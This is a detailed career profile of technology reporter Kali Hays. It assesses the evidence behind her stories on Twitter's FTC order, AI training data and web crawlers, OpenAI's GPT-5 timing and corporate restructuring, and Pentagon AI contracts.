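# Kali Hays: her career as a technology reporter, from the trade press to the BBC

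## Early career in the business and fashion trade press, to 2021

Kali Hays is an American journalist who covers artificial intelligence (AI) and the technology business for BBC News. She began at specialist news services for investors and lawyers, then spent four years at the fashion newspaper *Women's Wear Daily* (WWD). She moved to technology reporting in September 2021, when Business Insider hired her to cover social media.

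| Dates | Employer | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2017, probably from 2012 or 2013 | Prospect News | Distressed debt and bankruptcy |
| Before February 2017 | Law360 | Legal news |
| February 2017 to April 2021 | *Women's Wear Daily* | Finance, business and legal news, later media, fashion and beauty |
| September 2021 to August 2024 | Business Insider (then called Insider) | Social media companies, later AI |
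| August 2024 to January 2025 | Fortune | West Coast technology, above all AI companies |
| From 2025 | BBC News | AI and the technology business |

Most of these dates come from Talking Biz News, a website that tracks who joins and leaves business newsrooms, where Chris Roush posted short notices about several of Hays's job changes. *WWD reporter Hays has departed* (Roush, 2021) dates her arrival at WWD to February 2017 and names Law360 and Prospect News as earlier employers, without dates for either. Prospect News was probably the first of the two, since Roush put Law360 directly before WWD. *Fortune tech correspondent Hays has resigned* (Roush, 2025) quotes her as writing, when she resigned in January 2025, that she had started "12 years ago". This suggests she started in 2012 or 2013, though she may have rounded the figure, and she did not name the newsroom where she started.

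Her first three employers are all trade publications, which serve people who work in a single industry, such as law, finance or fashion. Their readers already know the business and want detail they can use. WWD (2017) filled several pages of its 22 November edition with talks from its own Los Angeles conference, where executives described their sales methods to their peers. A vice president of the cosmetics company E.l.f. discussed its roster of some 1,000 influencers with small followings, and a Pinterest manager explained why his company was betting on search by camera. Even the front-page celebrity story, about a Chanel sneaker that the singer Pharrell Williams had designed, dwelt on the resale market, where the 1,000-euro shoe was fetching up to $32,000.

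A reporter on such a publication usually has a beat, a subject or set of companies that he or she covers continuously. Someone who has followed a company for two years knows who works there and what its normal announcements look like, and is more likely to notice a change. When Alistair Barr, then deputy technology editor at Insider, welcomed Hays to his team in August 2021, he named beats that he still had to fill, including Asian technology, e-commerce marketplaces and Apple (Roush, 2021, *Insider hires Hays to cover social media*).

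Beat reporters compete for exclusives, which are stories with facts that no other outlet has published. The facts often come from insiders who will not give their names, but not always. In April 2018, Fortune covered rumours that Anna Wintour, the longtime editor of Vogue, would leave, and presented them as rumours (Bach, 2018). Seven years later, Axios' *Condé Nast prepared for Wintour to go, but she's not leaving yet* (2025) was labelled "Exclusive", and its source was the chief executive of Vogue's publisher, speaking openly. The label means that the outlet had the story first and does not indicate how strong the evidence is.

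### Prospect News and Law360

At Prospect News, Hays reported for a daily newsletter on distressed debt and bankruptcy in the United States and abroad. Distressed debt is bonds and loans that investors doubt will be repaid in full. Traders commonly call a bond distressed when its yield is at least ten percentage points above that of US government debt. Such bonds sell at a deep discount to buyers who are betting that the company will recover, or that a bankruptcy court will award them more than they paid.

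The bet depends on where a creditor ranks in the order of repayment. In a Chapter 11 case, the usual form of corporate reorganisation in the United States, the company keeps trading while a court stops creditors from collecting, and it then proposes a plan for dividing its value. Lenders with a claim on particular assets come first, unsecured creditors after them and shareholders last. A creditor low in the order may get nothing. News of a new loan, a contested valuation or a judge's impatience can therefore move a bond's price within hours, and subscribers to a distressed-debt newsletter pay to get that news early.

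The reporter works mostly from documents. Reorg, a comparable service, advertises commentary on financial and legal filings, live courtroom reports, scoops, and models that estimate which ranks of creditors will be repaid and how much. The job requires reading a balance sheet and a court docket (the running list of everything the parties and the judge file in a case) and writing up both on the same day.

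Lawyers read Law360 to keep up with their clients, their rivals and their own area of practice. Subscribers get daily news and alerts on organisations and industries they choose, an archive of more than 450,000 articles and a database of over 2.1 million cases. Its reporters watch the courts for new complaints, motions and rulings, and quickly explain what each side wants and what the judge decided.

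*BCBG Max Azria Hits Ch. 11 Amid Retail Store Closings* (2017) is a typical Law360 article, though Hays probably didn't write it, since it appeared the month after she joined WWD. BCBG, a women's clothing company, had filed for bankruptcy in New York a few weeks after announcing that it would close 120 shops. It wanted to restructure more than $500 million of debt and leave Chapter 11 within six months. Law360 cited a court filing in which the company's chief restructuring officer blamed the move away from physical shops, changing tastes, expensive leases, a weak wholesale and licensing business, and costly investments overseas.

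A filing like this is good evidence because it is public, a named officer vouches for it, and anyone can check the reporter's account against it. But it is also the company's own version of events, and an officer who hopes to keep creditors patient has reason to dwell on the market and say little about management. A reporter on this beat has to use the document while allowing for the officer's interest.

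### *Women's Wear Daily*, 2017 to 2021

WWD has covered the fashion industry since 1910. It is the flagship of Fairchild Media, which belongs to Penske Media Corporation, according to Hachette Book Group, a publisher of its books. Roush wrote that Hays at first covered finance, business, legal and media news that mattered to fashion, retail and beauty companies, so she was applying her old subjects to one industry. Those subjects overlapped a good deal with fashion news in 2017, when clothing chains like BCBG were in bankruptcy court. When she left in 2021 she was a senior reporter, and Roush described her field as media, fashion, beauty and related industries.

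An early example of Hays's business reporting is her contribution to David Moin's front-page retail story of 22 November 2017, two days before Black Friday. Moin reported that retailers were more optimistic about the Christmas season than they had been for some years, and he attributed this to the wider economy, growth in online sales and the previous quarter's results. He contrasted it with the recent troubles caused by Amazon and its price war with Wal-Mart, younger customers who preferred experiences to things, and a political climate that had distracted people from shopping. Nine months into the job, Hays was contributing to the main business story of the retail year, though the credit does not show which parts were hers.

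A clearer example of her reporting on media companies is an April 2019 story about Condé Nast, the publisher of Vogue and Vanity Fair. MediaPost's *Conde Nast Quietly Cuts Magazine Staff As Mastheads Shrink* (2019) summarised it. Hays compared the two magazines' mastheads, the printed lists of who works there, with those from six months before. Vogue had 12 fewer names and Vanity Fair 13 fewer. The company told her it had let go of "less than 10" people in the period. A spokesperson added that some of the missing names belonged to freelancers whose stints had ended, and that other people had moved to a "creative group" outside any single magazine.

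The two sets of figures are compatible. If the company's number covered the same two magazines, dismissals account for at most nine of the 25 names, and freelancers, transfers and resignations must account for the other 16 or more. MediaPost named several people who had left voluntarily, including the style editor of Vogue's website, who went to work for Victoria Beckham's brand and whom the magazine did not plan to replace. Because a dismissal and an unfilled vacancy look the same on a masthead, the count was evidence that the magazines were shrinking but much weaker evidence of layoffs. Still, the method was clever, because it relied on mastheads anyone could compare and got a figure out of a company that had made its cuts quietly.

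The count also fitted other reporters' findings. Digiday's *'Crazy-making'* described low morale at Condé Nast after Bob Sauerberg, then its chief executive, set out a five-year plan. Glamour had ended its regular monthly print edition, Wired had laid off five people, and the company had dropped the teams that made Snapchat editions of Vogue, Wired and GQ. Sauerberg stepped down in November 2018 in a restructuring that merged the American and international businesses. Condé Nast named Roger Lynch, the former head of the music streaming service Pandora, as his successor in the same month as Hays's story.

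Hays had covered Condé Nast as an employer in decline. By September 2025, Axios reported, the publisher was struggling with a fall in search traffic because of AI and had signed a licensing deal with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

Hays continued to report on legal cases until the end of her time at WWD. On 27 October 2020 she covered a ruling in the writer E. Jean Carroll's defamation suit against Donald Trump, then president. Carroll had accused Trump of raping her in the 1990s, and she sued over what he said when he denied it. WWD (2020) ran Hays's report in Memo Pad, its media news column, under the headline "Trump Can't Dodge E. Jean Carroll Suit, Judge Says".

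Trump's side argued that the government, represented by the Department of Justice, should replace him as the defendant. This would have ended the suit, because federal law does not allow people to sue the government for defamation. The judge refused the substitution and let the case against Trump proceed, according to WFDD's *E. Jean Carroll Suit Against Trump To Proceed*.

The case was relevant to a fashion newspaper because Carroll wrote an advice column in Elle for decades and said the assault happened in a dressing room at Bergdorf Goodman, the New York department store. Courthouse News' *Trump can't dodge claim in civil rape case nearing trial* noted the location in an account of a later suit. Trump maintained that he had never met her. She won that later suit, for sexual abuse and defamation, according to WHYY's *E. Jean Carroll, who won a sex abuse and defamation lawsuit*.

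The Carroll ruling was public, and Lucas (2020), in *E. Jean Carroll Suit Against Trump To Proceed*, covered it for National Public Radio on the same day, so Hays's report was not an exclusive. It required the skill she had used at Law360 of reading a decision and getting the procedure right under time pressure. The masthead story was more original, since Hays had to think of the question before there was anything to report.

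### Departure in April 2021

Roush reported on 19 April 2021 that Hays had left WWD. She explained on Twitter that she had "some new prospects" and was excited at the chance to finish ongoing projects "in this lifetime". She did not name the projects or a new employer in the statement Roush quoted. In mid-August, Insider announced that she would cover social media from Los Angeles, starting in early September.

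In August 2021 Roush correctly wrote that Hays had left WWD "earlier this year". He repeated the sentence in *Fortune hires Hays as West Coast tech correspondent* (Roush, 2024) and in his notice of January 2025. Read alone, it would put her departure in 2024 or 2025. But both later notices also give September 2021 as the start of her time at Business Insider, and the notice from April 2021 confirms that she left WWD that year.

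## Business Insider, 2021 to 2024: from social media companies to AI

At Insider, Hays joined a growing Big Tech team that covered "the world's most powerful companies, entrepreneurs and technologies", as Roush put it. On the social media beat, she mainly covered Meta (still called Facebook when she arrived), Twitter and Snap, which makes Snapchat.

Snap, Meta and Twitter all rely on advertising, and all three laid off staff in 2022. Snap cut about a fifth of its employees in August. In November Meta cut more than 11,000 jobs, and Twitter cut about half of its workforce. At WWD, Hays had compared mastheads to find out how many people had left Vogue. Technology companies publish no similar list, so reporters depend heavily on employees who pass on memos and messages to learn who has left and what managers have told the remaining staff.

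### Twitter and the Federal Trade Commission

Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022 and made his first large round of layoffs on 4 November. A week later, Fortune (2022) described a memo in which Musk's lawyer, Alex Spiro, told employees that they would not go to jail if Twitter broke a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. "It is the company's liability," he wrote. Insider had reported the memo first. The story was on Hays's beat, but Fortune credited only the newsroom, so either she or a colleague may have written it.

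Bloomberg had also seen the memo, so there is little doubt that it was genuine. It is good evidence that some employees were frightened and that Musk's side wanted to calm them, but weaker evidence about the law, because Spiro represented Musk and had good reason to sound reassuring.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Opposition to X Corp.'s Motion for Protective Order* (2023), written after Musk had renamed the company X Corp., sets out the history of the settlement. In 2011 the FTC accused Twitter of misleading users about how well it protected their data. Twitter accepted an order that forbade further false claims and required a security programme with regular outside assessments. In 2022 the government alleged that Twitter had broken this order by asking users for telephone numbers and email addresses for security purposes and then also using them to target advertisements.

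Twitter agreed to pay a $150 million penalty and accepted a stricter order. The order required the company to assess the privacy risks of each new product before launch, restrict access to user data, hire an outside assessor, and give the FTC records on request.

The layoffs worried the FTC because a company needs staff to do all this. Within days of the first round, the chief privacy officer, the chief information security officer and the chief compliance officer resigned. They had been the last three members of the committee that kept Twitter's data practices in line with the order. Lea Kissner, the former security chief, later testified that about half of the controls in the security programme had no one responsible for them. Damien Kieran, the former privacy chief, put the figure for the privacy programme at about 37%.

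Seth Wilson, a former security director, testified that at a meeting on or about 10 November 2022, Musk called himself "the single person responsible" and said that he was liable. Musk's lawyer, Spiro, wrote in his memo that the company was liable. Around the same time, Musk rushed out a paid verification service without the company's normal privacy and security review. Twitter suspended it a day after launch, following reports of fake accounts and impersonation.

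The government's lawyers chose this testimony to support their case, and X Corp. accused the FTC of bias and witness tampering. But the witnesses testified under oath about programmes they had run.

According to Hays's biography at Business Insider, the FTC cited her work in its investigation of Twitter. The Justice Department's brief does not cite her, and the press articles it lists come from Forbes, The Washington Post and CNN. The brief also cites a letter that the FTC sent Twitter on 10 November 2022 to support its statement that the press had reported many of the changes at the company. If the FTC cited Hays, it probably did so in that letter or a similar one.

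Such a citation would mean that FTC staff saw her reporting as a reason to ask questions, not that they accepted every detail. They later questioned five former employees themselves. X Corp. asked a federal court in California to release it from the order, and a magistrate judge refused on 16 November 2023. The judge ruled that the court "lacks the power" to lift obligations that the FTC has imposed, as quoted in Law360's *United States of America v. Twitter, Inc* (2022).

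### Investors and copyrighted training data, November 2023

Hays was writing about AI by the month of that ruling. She covered training data, the text, images or other material that developers use to build an AI model. A large language model such as GPT-4 learns by predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, in existing text. After each batch of predictions, the training software compares them with the actual text and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the right words more likely. A capable model needs trillions of words or fragments, which come mainly from the web and from books. Much of this text is under copyright, and a developer has to copy it to use it.

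US law permits some copying without the owner's consent under a doctrine called fair use. Whether fair use covers training AI models was unsettled in 2023, and on 30 August the US Copyright Office invited opinions. Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm that invests in start-ups that build AI and others that rely on it, replied with *Comments of a16z* (2023), dated 30 October.

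Hays reported the firm's central objection. The firm wrote that making developers bear the cost of copyright liability for their models would "either kill or significantly hamper their development". The Illusion of More, a blog on copyright, credited Hays by name when it repeated the quotation. Gizmodo credited Insider and was scathing about the firm, objecting that AI developers were using people's work to make a product that competes with those people and sometimes replaces them.

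The firm warned about cost, but a high cost does not by itself make copying lawful. In fair use cases, courts also consider whether the copy harms the market for the original, which was Gizmodo's complaint. The firm's better argument is that there are so many owners to pay. OpenAI has since signed licensing agreements with publishers, so a rich developer can evidently pay some of them. Finding and paying everyone who has written a web page would be far harder, and a small start-up might not be able to afford even the large publishers.

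The firm's comment was a public document, like the court filings Hays had read at Law360, so she didn't need an insider to get it. Her contribution was to pick it out from thousands of replies and recognize that its frankness about money was news.

### The GPT-5 report, March 2024

Hays relied on insiders for her next major AI story. In March 2024 she and her colleague Darius Rafieyan reported that OpenAI was on course to release GPT-5 in the middle of the year. The Decoder's *GPT-5, reportedly coming this summer, is "materially better" than GPT-4* attributed the report to two anonymous sources. Some business customers had already seen demonstrations of GPT-5. It was expected to fix GPT-4's "laziness", a common complaint from users at the time.

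One of the people who had seen GPT-5 was a chief executive whose company's data OpenAI had used in the demonstration. CGTN's *OpenAI reportedly to launch 'materially better' GPT-5 in mid-2024* (2024) quotes him as saying, "It's really good, like materially better." OpenAI had also hinted to him that the model had unreleased abilities, including calling on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own.

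According to the report, OpenAI had set no release date. It was still training the model and would then have to test it for safety, and either stage could delay the launch. Many outlets repeated the story, and their headlines emphasized the summer date more than the reasons it might be delayed.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than a year after the date Hays and Rafieyan had given. In the same month as their story, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the company had "a lot of other important things to release first", and would not commit even to the name GPT-5. Fortune (2025) quoted the interview the following February, after several reports had described the new model as late and over budget.

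The sources may have been right about OpenAI's plans in March 2024, because a company can intend to release a product in June and then delay it after finding that it isn't good enough. The chief executive could reliably describe how the model had handled his company's data at the demonstration, though OpenAI had prepared the session and presumably wanted his business. But he knew only what OpenAI had shown and told him, so he was in a poor position to judge how long the training and safety tests would take.

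He also may not have seen the model that OpenAI eventually sold as GPT-5. The Decoder acknowledged this possibility at the time, describing the model as GPT-5 "or at least OpenAI's next large AI model".

### Web crawlers and robots.txt

In June 2024 Hays returned to training data, reporting on how AI companies collect it. They use web crawlers, programs that automatically visit and copy web pages. A crawler starts with a list of addresses and requests the first page, as a browser would. It saves a copy, adds the page's links to its list and moves on to the next address. Repeating this billions of times produces a copy of much of the public web.

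Search engines have long worked this way, and most website owners welcomed them because a search engine sends visitors in return for the copy. An AI model can answer a reader's question from the copy alone. The owner then pays for the computing power that serves the crawler and may get no visitors in return.

An owner who objects can put up a robots.txt file, a plain text file at the top level of the site that asks named crawlers to stay away. Two lines are enough to turn away GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler:

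```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line names the crawler, and the second lists the part of the site it should not visit. A single slash means the whole site, while "/archive/" would cover only that folder. A compliant crawler requests this file first, checks for its own name and skips the pages listed there.

Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. A website's server will still send a page to a crawler that hasn't read the file or ignores it. An owner who wants to enforce the rule has to add something else, such as a password or a filter that blocks the crawler's known addresses. According to Tom's Hardware's *Several AI companies said to be ignoring robots dot txt exclusion*, the system dates from the mid-1990s and was originally meant to stop crawlers from overloading websites. It has no legal force, but crawlers had traditionally respected it.

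A robots.txt rule applies to the crawler it names, so a site owner who disallows GPTBot has not disallowed ClaudeBot, which belongs to OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Owners can disallow all crawlers at once, but that includes search engines. They therefore have to add new crawlers by name, and many do so late. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, counted the sites that mention each crawler. By November 2023, GPTBot appeared in the files of 578,000 sites. ClaudeBot first appeared that December, on 2,382 sites, and had reached only about 30,000 four months later. Calvano suggested that few owners had yet heard of the newer crawlers. His counts are not quite the number of sites that disallow each crawler, because a robots.txt file can also give permission.

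Owners face a harder choice with Google. Tom's Hardware reported that publishers who used robots.txt to keep their work out of Google's AI summaries also disappeared from its search results, and so lost readers.

### TollBit, OpenAI and Anthropic, June 2024

On 21 June 2024 the start-up TollBit warned publishers in a letter that AI companies were getting round robots.txt. The letter named neither the companies nor the publishers affected, according to Reuters' *AI firms accused of scraping publisher sites without permission* (2024), which first reported the letter. Hays identified two of the companies as OpenAI and Anthropic. RetailWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Disregard Web Scraping Rules for Bots* (2024) attributed her information to a TollBit analyst and another person familiar with the matter.

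Naming the companies made the story much bigger, because both had publicly promised to respect robots.txt. Until then, suspicion had centred on Perplexity, an AI search company. Forbes had accused it of plagiarism, and Wired had reported that it was taking material from Wired and other Condé Nast titles despite their robots.txt files. Hays had covered Condé Nast's shrinking magazines at WWD, and the company was now among the publishers trying to keep crawlers out.

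TollBit based its warning on its customers' server logs, which record every request for a page. "The more publisher logs we ingest, the more this pattern emerges," it wrote in the letter, as quoted by Tom's Hardware. A log is good evidence that a program calling itself GPTBot requested a page that the site had closed to it. It is much weaker evidence about a program that gives a false name, and it doesn't show what a company did with the page afterwards. A developer might add the page to its training data, or use it once to answer a question from someone who had asked a chatbot to look at it. Publishers may object to both uses, but only the first is training, and accounts of the letter tended to treat all the copying as training.

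TollBit also stood to gain from the alarm. It presents itself as an intermediary that helps publishers charge AI companies for their content, and publishers who believe robots.txt has failed have more reason to hire one. In May 2024 it said that 50 websites were using its services, a small sample, probably weighted towards publishers already worried about AI.

The finding may still be true. Any publisher could check it against its own logs, and TollBit depended on publishers' trust, so inventing the pattern would have been risky. But outsiders could not test the claim about OpenAI and Anthropic, because it came from two people, at least one of whom worked for TollBit.

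Neither company commented on the findings. OpenAI had written in a blog post in May that it takes crawler permissions "into account each time we train a new model", which leaves it free to consider a request and still refuse it. 404 Media had quoted Anthropic's policy in an article about the company's crawler visiting the repair website iFixit a million times in a single day. Anthropic wrote that its crawling "should not be intrusive or disruptive", and that owners who wished to opt out should change their robots.txt file. If TollBit was right, their sites could still be copied after they did so.

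Publishers could also do little to enforce robots.txt itself in court, but when a crawler ignored their wishes they could sue for breach of copyright, as The New York Times had done, or negotiate a licence. This made the question in Hays's story of the previous November, whether developers may train on copyrighted work without paying, more pressing. If courts accepted that they may, publishers would lose their best claim and much of their bargaining power. Hays kept covering the subject after she moved to Fortune in August 2024, where one of her first stories was about a new crawler at Meta.

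*Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, a 2025 paper by Taein Kim and colleagues, provides better evidence on compliance. Over 40 days, the researchers varied the rules on their institution's websites and tracked 130 crawlers that identified themselves. The crawlers were less likely to obey stricter rules, and some kinds, including those that serve AI search engines, rarely checked the file. The researchers had no licensing service to sell, and their results support TollBit's general warning. However, the results do not establish what OpenAI and Anthropic were doing in June 2024.

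## Fortune, August 2024 to January 2025: OpenAI, Meta and government AI contracts

Fortune hired Hays as its West Coast technology correspondent in August 2024, and she stayed for about five months. Roush posted the notice of her hiring on 22 August, two days after the magazine published Hays's story about a new web crawler at Meta.

### Crawlers at Meta and ByteDance

Hays (2024), in *A new web crawler launched by Meta last month*, reported that Meta had begun copying websites for AI training data with a crawler called Meta External Agent. Three firms that track crawlers told her it existed. One of them, Dark Visitors, which offers website owners a tool for blocking crawlers, compared it to OpenAI's GPTBot. Meta had not announced the crawler but had added a tab about it to a website for developers. Hays used old copies of web pages in the Internet Archive to date that change to late July.

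Hays had used much the same method at WWD to compare Condé Nast's mastheads, but the evidence was better this time because the new tab described the crawler.

A Meta spokesperson did not deny the crawler's purpose, but said the company had run a crawler under a different name "for years", for uses such as showing previews of shared links. He added that Meta, like other companies, trained its models on publicly available content, and that it had recently updated its advice to publishers on how to keep its AI crawlers out.

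Close to 25% of the world's most popular websites were blocking OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, according to data from Dark Visitors, and only 2% were blocking Meta's. But site owners have to block a crawler by name. GPTBot had been known since 2023, while Meta's crawler was about a month old and, as Hays noted, Meta had barely publicised it. The gap is therefore poor evidence that publishers objected less to Meta than to OpenAI.

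Hays also suggested that Meta's own data might no longer be enough for its Llama models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told investors earlier that year that its social platforms held more data than Common Crawl, an organisation that has copied about three billion web pages a month since 2011. But Meta had used Common Crawl's data to train the first Llama, so it had never relied on its own platforms alone. It may simply have wanted to collect web data itself.

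Six weeks later, in *TikTok's parent launched a web scraper* (Hays, 2024), she reported that another crawler, ByteDance's Bytespider, was copying data at about 25 times the rate of GPTBot and 3,000 times the rate of Anthropic's ClaudeBot. The figures came from Kasada, which manages bot traffic for customers and, like TollBit in her June story, earns money from publishers' worries about crawlers. Kasada had also recorded large spikes in Bytespider's activity in each of the previous six weeks, and its research indicated that the crawler did not follow robots.txt. ByteDance did not reply to her emails.

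Together the two ratios imply that GPTBot was about 120 times as active as ClaudeBot, which is surprising because ClaudeBot had visited iFixit a million times in one day that summer. Kasada presumably measured traffic to its own customers' sites, so its data would understate the activity of a crawler that mostly visited other sites.

Other evidence supports the main finding but not the launch date. Hays wrote, citing Kasada, that ByteDance had released Bytespider "sometime in April". The marketing news site PPC Land cites website owners who found it in their server logs as early as 2018, and suggests that ByteDance built it for a search engine and expanded it for AI training in 2023 and 2024. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the web, found in June 2024 that Bytespider made more requests than any other AI crawler and reached about 40% of the sites on Cloudflare's network.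 Bytespider later lost that lead, and its share of AI crawler traffic fell from 14.1% to 2.4% between January and July 2025.

Whether Bytespider obeys robots.txt is disputed. ByteDance tells site owners in its documentation that it does. TollBit found in the first half of 2026 that Bytespider reached forbidden pages on close to half of the European sites that named it in robots.txt. But any program can use Bytespider's name, and ByteDance offers no secure way to tell the real crawler from an impostor.

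### OpenAI's corporate structure

Hays's most consequential story at Fortune, *Sam Altman told OpenAI staff the company's non-profit corporate structure will change* (Hays, 2024), appeared on 13 September 2024. According to two people familiar with a recent weekly staff meeting, Altman had told employees there that OpenAI would move away from control by a non-profit, probably in 2025. Other outlets had reported for months that he was considering a change, but Hays was the first to report that he had told the whole staff it would happen.

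At the time, OpenAI's non-profit controlled a for-profit company, which controlled a holding company, which controlled a second for-profit company. Microsoft and other outside investors put their money into the last of these. The non-profit's board therefore had authority over a business it had not paid for, and in November 2023 it used that authority to dismiss Altman, who returned five days later.

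The structure also capped the profits that investors and employees could receive, with anything above the cap going to the non-profit. OpenAI had set it up in 2019, when it estimated that building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would cost about $10 billion. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. By September 2024 the company was seeking new money at a valuation of more than $100 billion, and Hays wrote that a conventional structure would give investors a more certain return.

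OpenAI's spokesperson told her that the non-profit was "core to our mission and will continue to exist". The statement did not contradict the story, since a non-profit can continue to exist after losing control of a company.

OpenAI then published two different plans before it completed the change:

| Date | Who controls the business | What investors hold | What the non-profit holds |
|---|---|---|---|
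| September 2024, existing structure | The non-profit | A capped share of profits | Profits above the cap |
| December 2024, first plan | A public benefit corporation, independent of the non-profit | Ordinary shares | Shares, at a value set by independent advisers |
| May 2025, second plan | The non-profit | Ordinary shares | A large shareholding |
| October 2025, adopted structure | The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation | Ordinary shares | 26%, with a right to more |

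OpenAI (2024) set out the first plan in a blog post on 27 December. It would turn its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance its shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of others it affects. This corporation would "run and control" the business, while the non-profit would do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors wanted ordinary shares.

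Hays covered the post the same day in *OpenAI confirms plans to become a for-profit company* (Hays, 2024). She noted that the post was the first public confirmation of what Altman had told staff in September. She added that the existing terms excluded investors from any financial benefit from AGI, and that this exception would probably change along with the cap.

The plan lasted just over four months. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the non-profit would keep control after all. It made the decision after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had a say because the plan affected OpenAI's charitable assets. The conversion to a public benefit corporation and the removal of the profit cap would still go ahead.

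Investors thus got much of what they had wanted, but not independence from the board that had once fired Altman. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* noted that a future board could in theory dismiss him again, but judged this very unlikely because he now had much more influence over its members. *OpenAI's big reversal on its planned restructuring* (Oreskovic, 2025), from the desk of Hays's former editor, questioned whether the non-profit could meaningfully supervise a business from day to day, and whether new investors might dilute its control.

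OpenAI adopted a new structure on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation owns only 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, but has special voting rights to appoint and replace the company's directors on its own. Microsoft owns about 27%, and employees and other investors own 47%. The Foundation will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

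Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's stake was worth around $135 billion, which implies that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion. Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, until 2032, and a panel of independent experts will decide whether OpenAI has achieved AGI. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he had secured concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets.

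The doubt about supervision remains, because the Foundation and the company have nearly the same directors. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page, complained in October 2026 that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors were not also on the company's board. The second, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, had joined that September, about six weeks before a deadline in OpenAI's agreement with California. OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk had sued over the company's shift away from its non-profit origins, but a jury rejected his case in May 2026, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026).

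Hays's September report was right about what Altman told his staff, and OpenAI confirmed it in a December 2024 post. OpenAI restructured in 2025, as he had said it would, but stayed under non-profit control. As with the GPT-5 date, her sources accurately described an intention that the company later failed to carry out. The September report was stronger than the GPT-5 one because her sources were repeating a statement Altman had made to the entire staff, so many other people could have contradicted them.

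### Complaints about the release of o1

On 1 October 2024 Hays shared a byline with two Fortune colleagues on a story about OpenAI's safety testing. The company's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had announced her resignation the week before. *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reported that many employees had thought o1, a model designed for step-by-step reasoning, was not ready when OpenAI released it on 12 September. Some thought it was too inconsistent and not safe enough. Altman had pushed for a quick release, largely to show potential investors that OpenAI was still ahead.

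The story also described the release of an earlier model, GPT-4o, in May. A source said that safety teams had only nine days to assess it because OpenAI wanted to present it the day before a Google conference. A researcher later found that GPT-4o might exceed the company's own limit for persuasion, the ability to change people's views. OpenAI replied that those results came from a flaw in the test method and that the model had been safe to release.

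The three reporters interviewed current and former employees, who asked for anonymity because they feared breaking non-disclosure agreements. Several sources confirmed the GPT-4o account, parts of which The Wall Street Journal had already published. The new material on o1 was less well supported, since the reporters attributed most of its details to a single source. One co-founder had publicly mentioned a "fierce conflict" over computing power, not safety, during o1's development.

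OpenAI answered with a statement from two members of its board's safety committee, who said the company had evaluated o1 rigorously and released it safely. Murati's spokesperson denied that stress or management problems had influenced her decision to leave.

### Government spending and military contracts

Two weeks later, Hays again used public records in *The U.S. defense and homeland security departments have paid $700 million* (Hays, 2024), which drew on Fortune's review of published contract awards for AI work. The Department of Defense had awarded roughly $670 million to about 323 companies in the two years since the release of ChatGPT, 20% more than in the earlier comparison period. The Department of Homeland Security had awarded $22 million to 20 companies, more than triple its previous two-year total.

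The largest defence contract, $117 million for prototype algorithms for the Army, went to ECS, part of an IT consulting company. Palantir, a data analysis company that has long worked for the military, came second with $91 million. Most awards were between $1 million and $10 million.

A total like this depends on how officials describe each contract. Hays noted that it omitted a Palantir deal worth up to $480 million for the military's Maven system, because the department's records did not label the deal as AI. The total did include $4 million to a marketing firm for unspecified "marketing and artificial intelligence services" for the Coast Guard. The homeland security figure covers 2022 and 2023, so part of that money may predate ChatGPT, which came out at the end of November 2022.

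The total also excludes most of what the government might eventually spend. The Department of Defense had another 83 open-ended AI contracts, under which it orders work as needed, with potential values of $4 million to $60 million each. Brookings, a Washington research institute, put the potential value of the department's AI contracts at $4.3 billion in 2024. It counted 254 of the department's contracts in 2022, 657 in 2024 and 1,319 in 2026, which supports Hays's report that military spending on AI was growing.

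In November, Hays (2024) reported in *The new 'land grab' for AI companies, from Meta to OpenAI* that military agencies were testing models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral. Meta and OpenAI had originally prohibited military use of their models but had since dropped or relaxed their bans. In 2018, employee protests had led Google to promise not to develop AI for weapons.

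Hays gave several reasons for the change. AI was extremely expensive to build, and the Pentagon could pay for years. Investors had come to see defence work as respectable, and employees were less inclined to protest after the layoffs of 2022 and 2023. But she reported that most of the work was small in scale and often mundane, such as sorting data. The AI executive who called the rush a "massive land grab" said that most AI products were "not that useful yet".

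This story put the Department of Defense's AI contracts at close to $1 billion over two years, up from $670 million six weeks earlier, and did not explain the difference. Hays correctly expected a contract with a major AI company to be worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts of up to $200 million each (Bowden, 2025, *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*).

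### Amodei on regulation and Meta's use of GPT-4

Hays had reported in 2023 on Andreessen Horowitz's objections to paying for training data. In November 2024, *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument* (Hays, 2024) covered a dispute between the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, over whether governments should regulate AI. Andreessen had written that "restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips". Amodei replied at a San Francisco conference that the brain is also "just math", since neurons add up signals, and that the whole universe is too. He said that by Andreessen's reasoning, nobody should have feared Hitler.

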